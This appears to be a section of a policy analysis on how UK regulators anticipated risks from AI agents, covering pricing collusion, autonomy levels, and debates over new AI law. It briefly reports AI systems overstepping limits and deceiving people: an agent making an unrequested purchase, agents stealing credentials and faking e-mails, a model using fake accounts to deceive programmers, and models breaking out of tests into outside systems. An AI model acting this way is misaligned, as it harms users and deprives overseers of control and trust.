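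Of these risks, regulators spotted collusion earliest, but the early warning did the least good. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, warned in March 2017 that pricing software might help companies fix prices. The next year, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs colluded without being told to. German petrol stations seem to have begun adopting pricing software in 2017, but the study linking it to higher margins didn't appear until 2020. Since 2024, San Francisco and then California have restricted some shared pricing tools. Nearly ten years after Vestager's warning, there still seems to be no law aimed at programs that learn on their own to keep prices high.

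The fourth warning came in February 2025, when the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen without asking him, for $31 including delivery. In December, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters that agents bring new risks, primarily because they can act so fast.

None of these alarms came from a call for views, a market survey or a compulsory incident report. The first three risks are a slightly unfair test of the monitoring, because people knew about them before the DRCF asked for views in October 2025. Personal agents are a fairer test, and the British regulators did reasonably well on them. The CMA published guidance eight months before Meta launched Muse, and Meta improved its terms before the launch. The FCA was later, publishing its expectations for consumer products on 24 November, the day Muse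 came out. Rusu had expected such products to arrive "in earnest" early in 2026, and if they had, the FCA would have been most of a year late.

Horizon scanning also identified a risk that is not in the table. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) points out that the DRCF's March paper described simulations in which agents stole other users' credentials and fabricated e-mails. Four months later, Mythos 5 was using fake accounts to deceive real programmers. The warning came in time, but the British government's own testers still had to learn of the deception from their security monitoring.

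The table can't show how many risks the monitoring has missed, because a risk can't be dated until someone notices it. It also doesn't count false alarms, so a regulator that warned about everything would get a perfect score.

A year's notice is enough for guidance and contracts but far too little for legislation that starts from scratch. Meta could rewrite its terms in weeks or months. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the rules for many high-risk uses won't apply until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. Even in the shorter period between the DRCF's call for views and the FCA's expectations, the length of task that agents can finish would have grown about 13-fold if METR's latest doubling time had held throughout.

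### Were highly autonomous agents still theoretical?

A regulator also needs to know how far the technology has advanced. In March 2026, the DRCF described its fourth level of autonomy, the "collaborator", as mostly theoretical and its fifth, the "autonomous actor", as largely theoretical. It didn't say how long this would remain true.

The fourth level was already out of date in some fields. Anthropic had made the espionage campaign public four months before the DRCF's paper. The agent in that campaign ran most of the operation and needed human approval only at the main steps, much as a collaborator would. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was working at about that level on ordinary engineering projects.

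Banks look very different. Only about two of the 105 firms in the British survey had given agents broad autonomy. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that autonomous trading remains limited. Households can use OpenAI's always-on agents and Meta's Muse, but there seem to be no public figures on how much people let them do unsupervised.

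The fifth level still looks mostly theoretical. The DRCF defines it as including systems that improve themselves with little human help, and no product on sale clearly does that. Mythos 5 acted with alarming independence in July, but this happened in a test that went wrong, and nobody had deployed it to behave that way.

The DRCF had evidence that AI agents were improving quickly. On GAIA, a benchmark of everyday tasks that require tools, people scored 92% in the original study and GPT-4 scored 15%. By the time of the DRCF's paper, several of the best agents were scoring in the mid-to-high 80s. The DRCF advised caution because developers can improve a score by practising on the benchmark. The advice was generally sensible, but it made rapid progress easier to discount. On the Remote Labor Index, the best result rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

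So the judgement was about right for banks but already wrong for software when it was published. A single scale for the whole economy hides that difference, and the word "theoretical" makes it easier for regulators to put off a problem that others already have. A short list of actual products at each level, revised every few months, would probably have exposed the error.

### Does a warning call for new law?

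The four DRCF regulators agree that agents don't fall outside existing law. The best argument for this is that most of the relevant law concerns what happens to people, whatever the technology. The Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake without needing an AI statute. According to Stan, the FCA says a firm has to work out whether it needs authorisation once its agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions. Banks remain fully responsible even when they buy the AI from someone else.

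The law firm Lewis Silkin thinks the DRCF's paper covers risks well but offers few remedies, since its next steps are mostly more research and dialogue. The firm also sees a tension between the paper's claim that existing frameworks are adequate and its description of harms they were never designed for. Less than two weeks after the paper came out, the DRCF published a blog post saying that agents are outpacing oversight frameworks, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

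These positions are compatible, because a law can apply to conduct that a regulator can't detect or prove. Customers therefore have less reason than lawyers to be reassured that existing law applies. Where the law is vague, companies make their own rules. Lewis Silkin reports that many large buyers now forbid their suppliers to use agents at all, which rules out even an agent that only manages the supplier's own stock and never sees the buyer's data.

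UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) argues that regulators should wait, because "agentic AI" has no agreed definition and regulators who write rules before they understand the technology may block useful products without protecting anyone. UK Finance opposes even new guidance for now and prefers discussions between firms and regulators. IAPP reports that organisations that dealt with the DRCF also didn't want a law specifically about agents, but they did want to know how current laws apply.

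The EU's experience provides some support for this view. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the AI Act faces significant obstacles in governing agents because the EU wrote it before agents were widely used. Legislators who had tried to define an agent in 2025 might have had the same problem. However, the AI Act's difficulty is also an argument against relying on older laws, which were not written with agents in mind either, as UK Finance concedes.

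Its members also want more intervention than you would expect from the headline. They want regulators to review some payment rules and consider setting out what AI suppliers must tell banks, because suppliers may refuse to hand over enough documentation and a bank has little power over a giant technology company. They seem to want some rules for their suppliers while opposing premature ones for themselves. That position is self-interested, but it's consistent with the survey, in which only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth.

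British banks must usually refund customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, unless the customer was grossly negligent. UK Finance gives the example of a fake shop that fools a customer's agent into sending £600, and says it is unclear whether letting the agent pay was grossly negligent. Discussion between banks and regulators won't settle this for the customer, who needs a rule or a ruling on who bears the loss.

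### What Parliament wants

Two parliamentary committees think the regulators are too slow. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) came out in January. According to the law firm HFW, the committee concluded that a "wait-and-see" approach exposes consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It recommended that:

- the FCA publish guidance on how its rules apply to AI and when senior managers are accountable for harm
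- the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, run stress tests specifically for AI
- the Treasury designate major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties, which would bring their services to the financial sector under direct supervision

FIN's *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England rejected the "wait and see" label. They replied that existing frameworks cover AI and that they intervene in proportion to the risk. The Treasury added that it supports safe adoption, but not at any cost.

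The regulators' actions since then partly support both sides. The Bank was testing AI risks by April, so it wasn't simply waiting. The FCA's November expectations cover senior managers' responsibility for AI models, which is close to what the committee had requested ten months earlier. We can't tell from the dates whether the regulators were already going to do these things, which would make the criticism unfair, or whether the committee prompted them, which would make it useful.

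The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) goes much further. In September, the committee called for a new AI law and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions and a duty on developers as well as deployers to check for harm.

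The committee's best argument is about people who can't use the rights they already have. A customer who never hears about a lender's refusal is in that position. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), discusses a lack of transparency, the difficulty of finding out what caused a harm, and the limits of human oversight. The DRCF's complaint that technology companies' engagement wasn't consistently "early or open" also supports the committee, since a statute could require such engagement and the regulators could only request it.

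The case for a single regulator is weaker. The imaginary retail assistant concerns four regulators because it does four kinds of thing. A new body would still need to know about insurance, privacy and refunds, and it would take years to set up. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, says no country has an approach that is fit for purpose, so Britain has no working model to copy.

The government has so far relied on existing regulators. *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, a letter from the science and business departments (DSIT and DBT), asked 19 of them to publish plans and report on their progress every year. In response, the ICO promised an AI code of practice and dedicated guidance on agents in 2026/27. In April, the law firm Lewis Silkin didn't expect the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, to include an AI bill.

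The case for new law varies a lot between the four dated risks. A statute can't make a model immune to prompt injection, and breaking into computers has been a crime for decades. Consumer law already deals with a shop whose own agent misleads people. But if two pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement, this may break no law, so reminding businesses of their duties achieves little. The fake shop raises a narrower problem, which a change to the refund rules could fix without an AI bill.

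### Who watches what falls in between?

A general bill might help most with risks that no regulator is clearly responsible for, such as those from agents that use public services. Loosemore argues that rules for these agents shouldn't grow out of the rules for shopping, because public services are universal and mistakes often have profound consequences. The department that runs each service can look for strange claims in its own data, and tribunals and ombudsmen can deal with complaints afterwards. But nobody seems to have the job of noticing when one popular agent makes the same mistake on tax, housing and benefit forms.

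Monitoring can also fall behind when a product changes. The FCA says some personal agents won't need authorisation at launch but will need it later. An update could let a budgeting assistant move money, and the company would know before the regulator did. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that Mills wants the government to consider whether financial regulation should cover the use of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mills also said the FCA would need greater authority to keep up.

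Outsiders know least about models that companies use only internally, because these have no customers to complain and don't appear in market surveys. The EU's AI Act applies mainly once a company puts a model on the market. In Britain, AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. California's SB 53 goes furthest by requiring large frontier developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the law doesn't let the state run its own tests.

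People outside the laboratory can still be harmed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from what was supposed to be a controlled test, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover a January break-in by one of its models. In cases like these, the first outsider able to notice is probably the victim, who may not know that an AI model was involved.
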